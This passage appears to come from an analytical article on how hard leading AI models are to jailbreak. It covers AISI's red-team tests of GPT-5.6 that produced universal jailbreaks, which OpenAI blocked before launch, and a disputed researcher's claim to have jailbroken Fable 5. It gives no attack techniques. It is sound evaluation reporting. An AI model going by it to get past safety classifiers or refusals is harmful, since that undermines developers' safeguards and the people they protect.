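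If stronger safeguards had made jailbreaking take experts several times as long, GPT-5.6 should have taken days to jailbreak. It often took less, although AISI had inside information and may have learned a lot from its work on GPT-5.5. Davies has seen his team respond to every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it." If that pattern is continuing, the safeguards are getting stronger, as OpenAI says, but the best attackers are improving about as fast.

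AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 also produced the best-documented universal jailbreaks of a leading model since the start of July 2026. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks before launch, so the tests don't prove that the released version was equally easy to break. Nobody seems to have published an equally well-documented universal jailbreak of the released versions of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

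Claims on social media need more caution. In June, a researcher said he had jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined his examples and found that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of them, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. The company also pointed out that its classifiers run separately from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. Neither account is strong evidence, because Anthropic was judging its own product and the researcher's claim had no independent check.

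The lack of published jailbreaks is weak evidence that the cost has risen, because participants in the private bounties have agreed to keep theirs secret and criminals have good reason to do the same.
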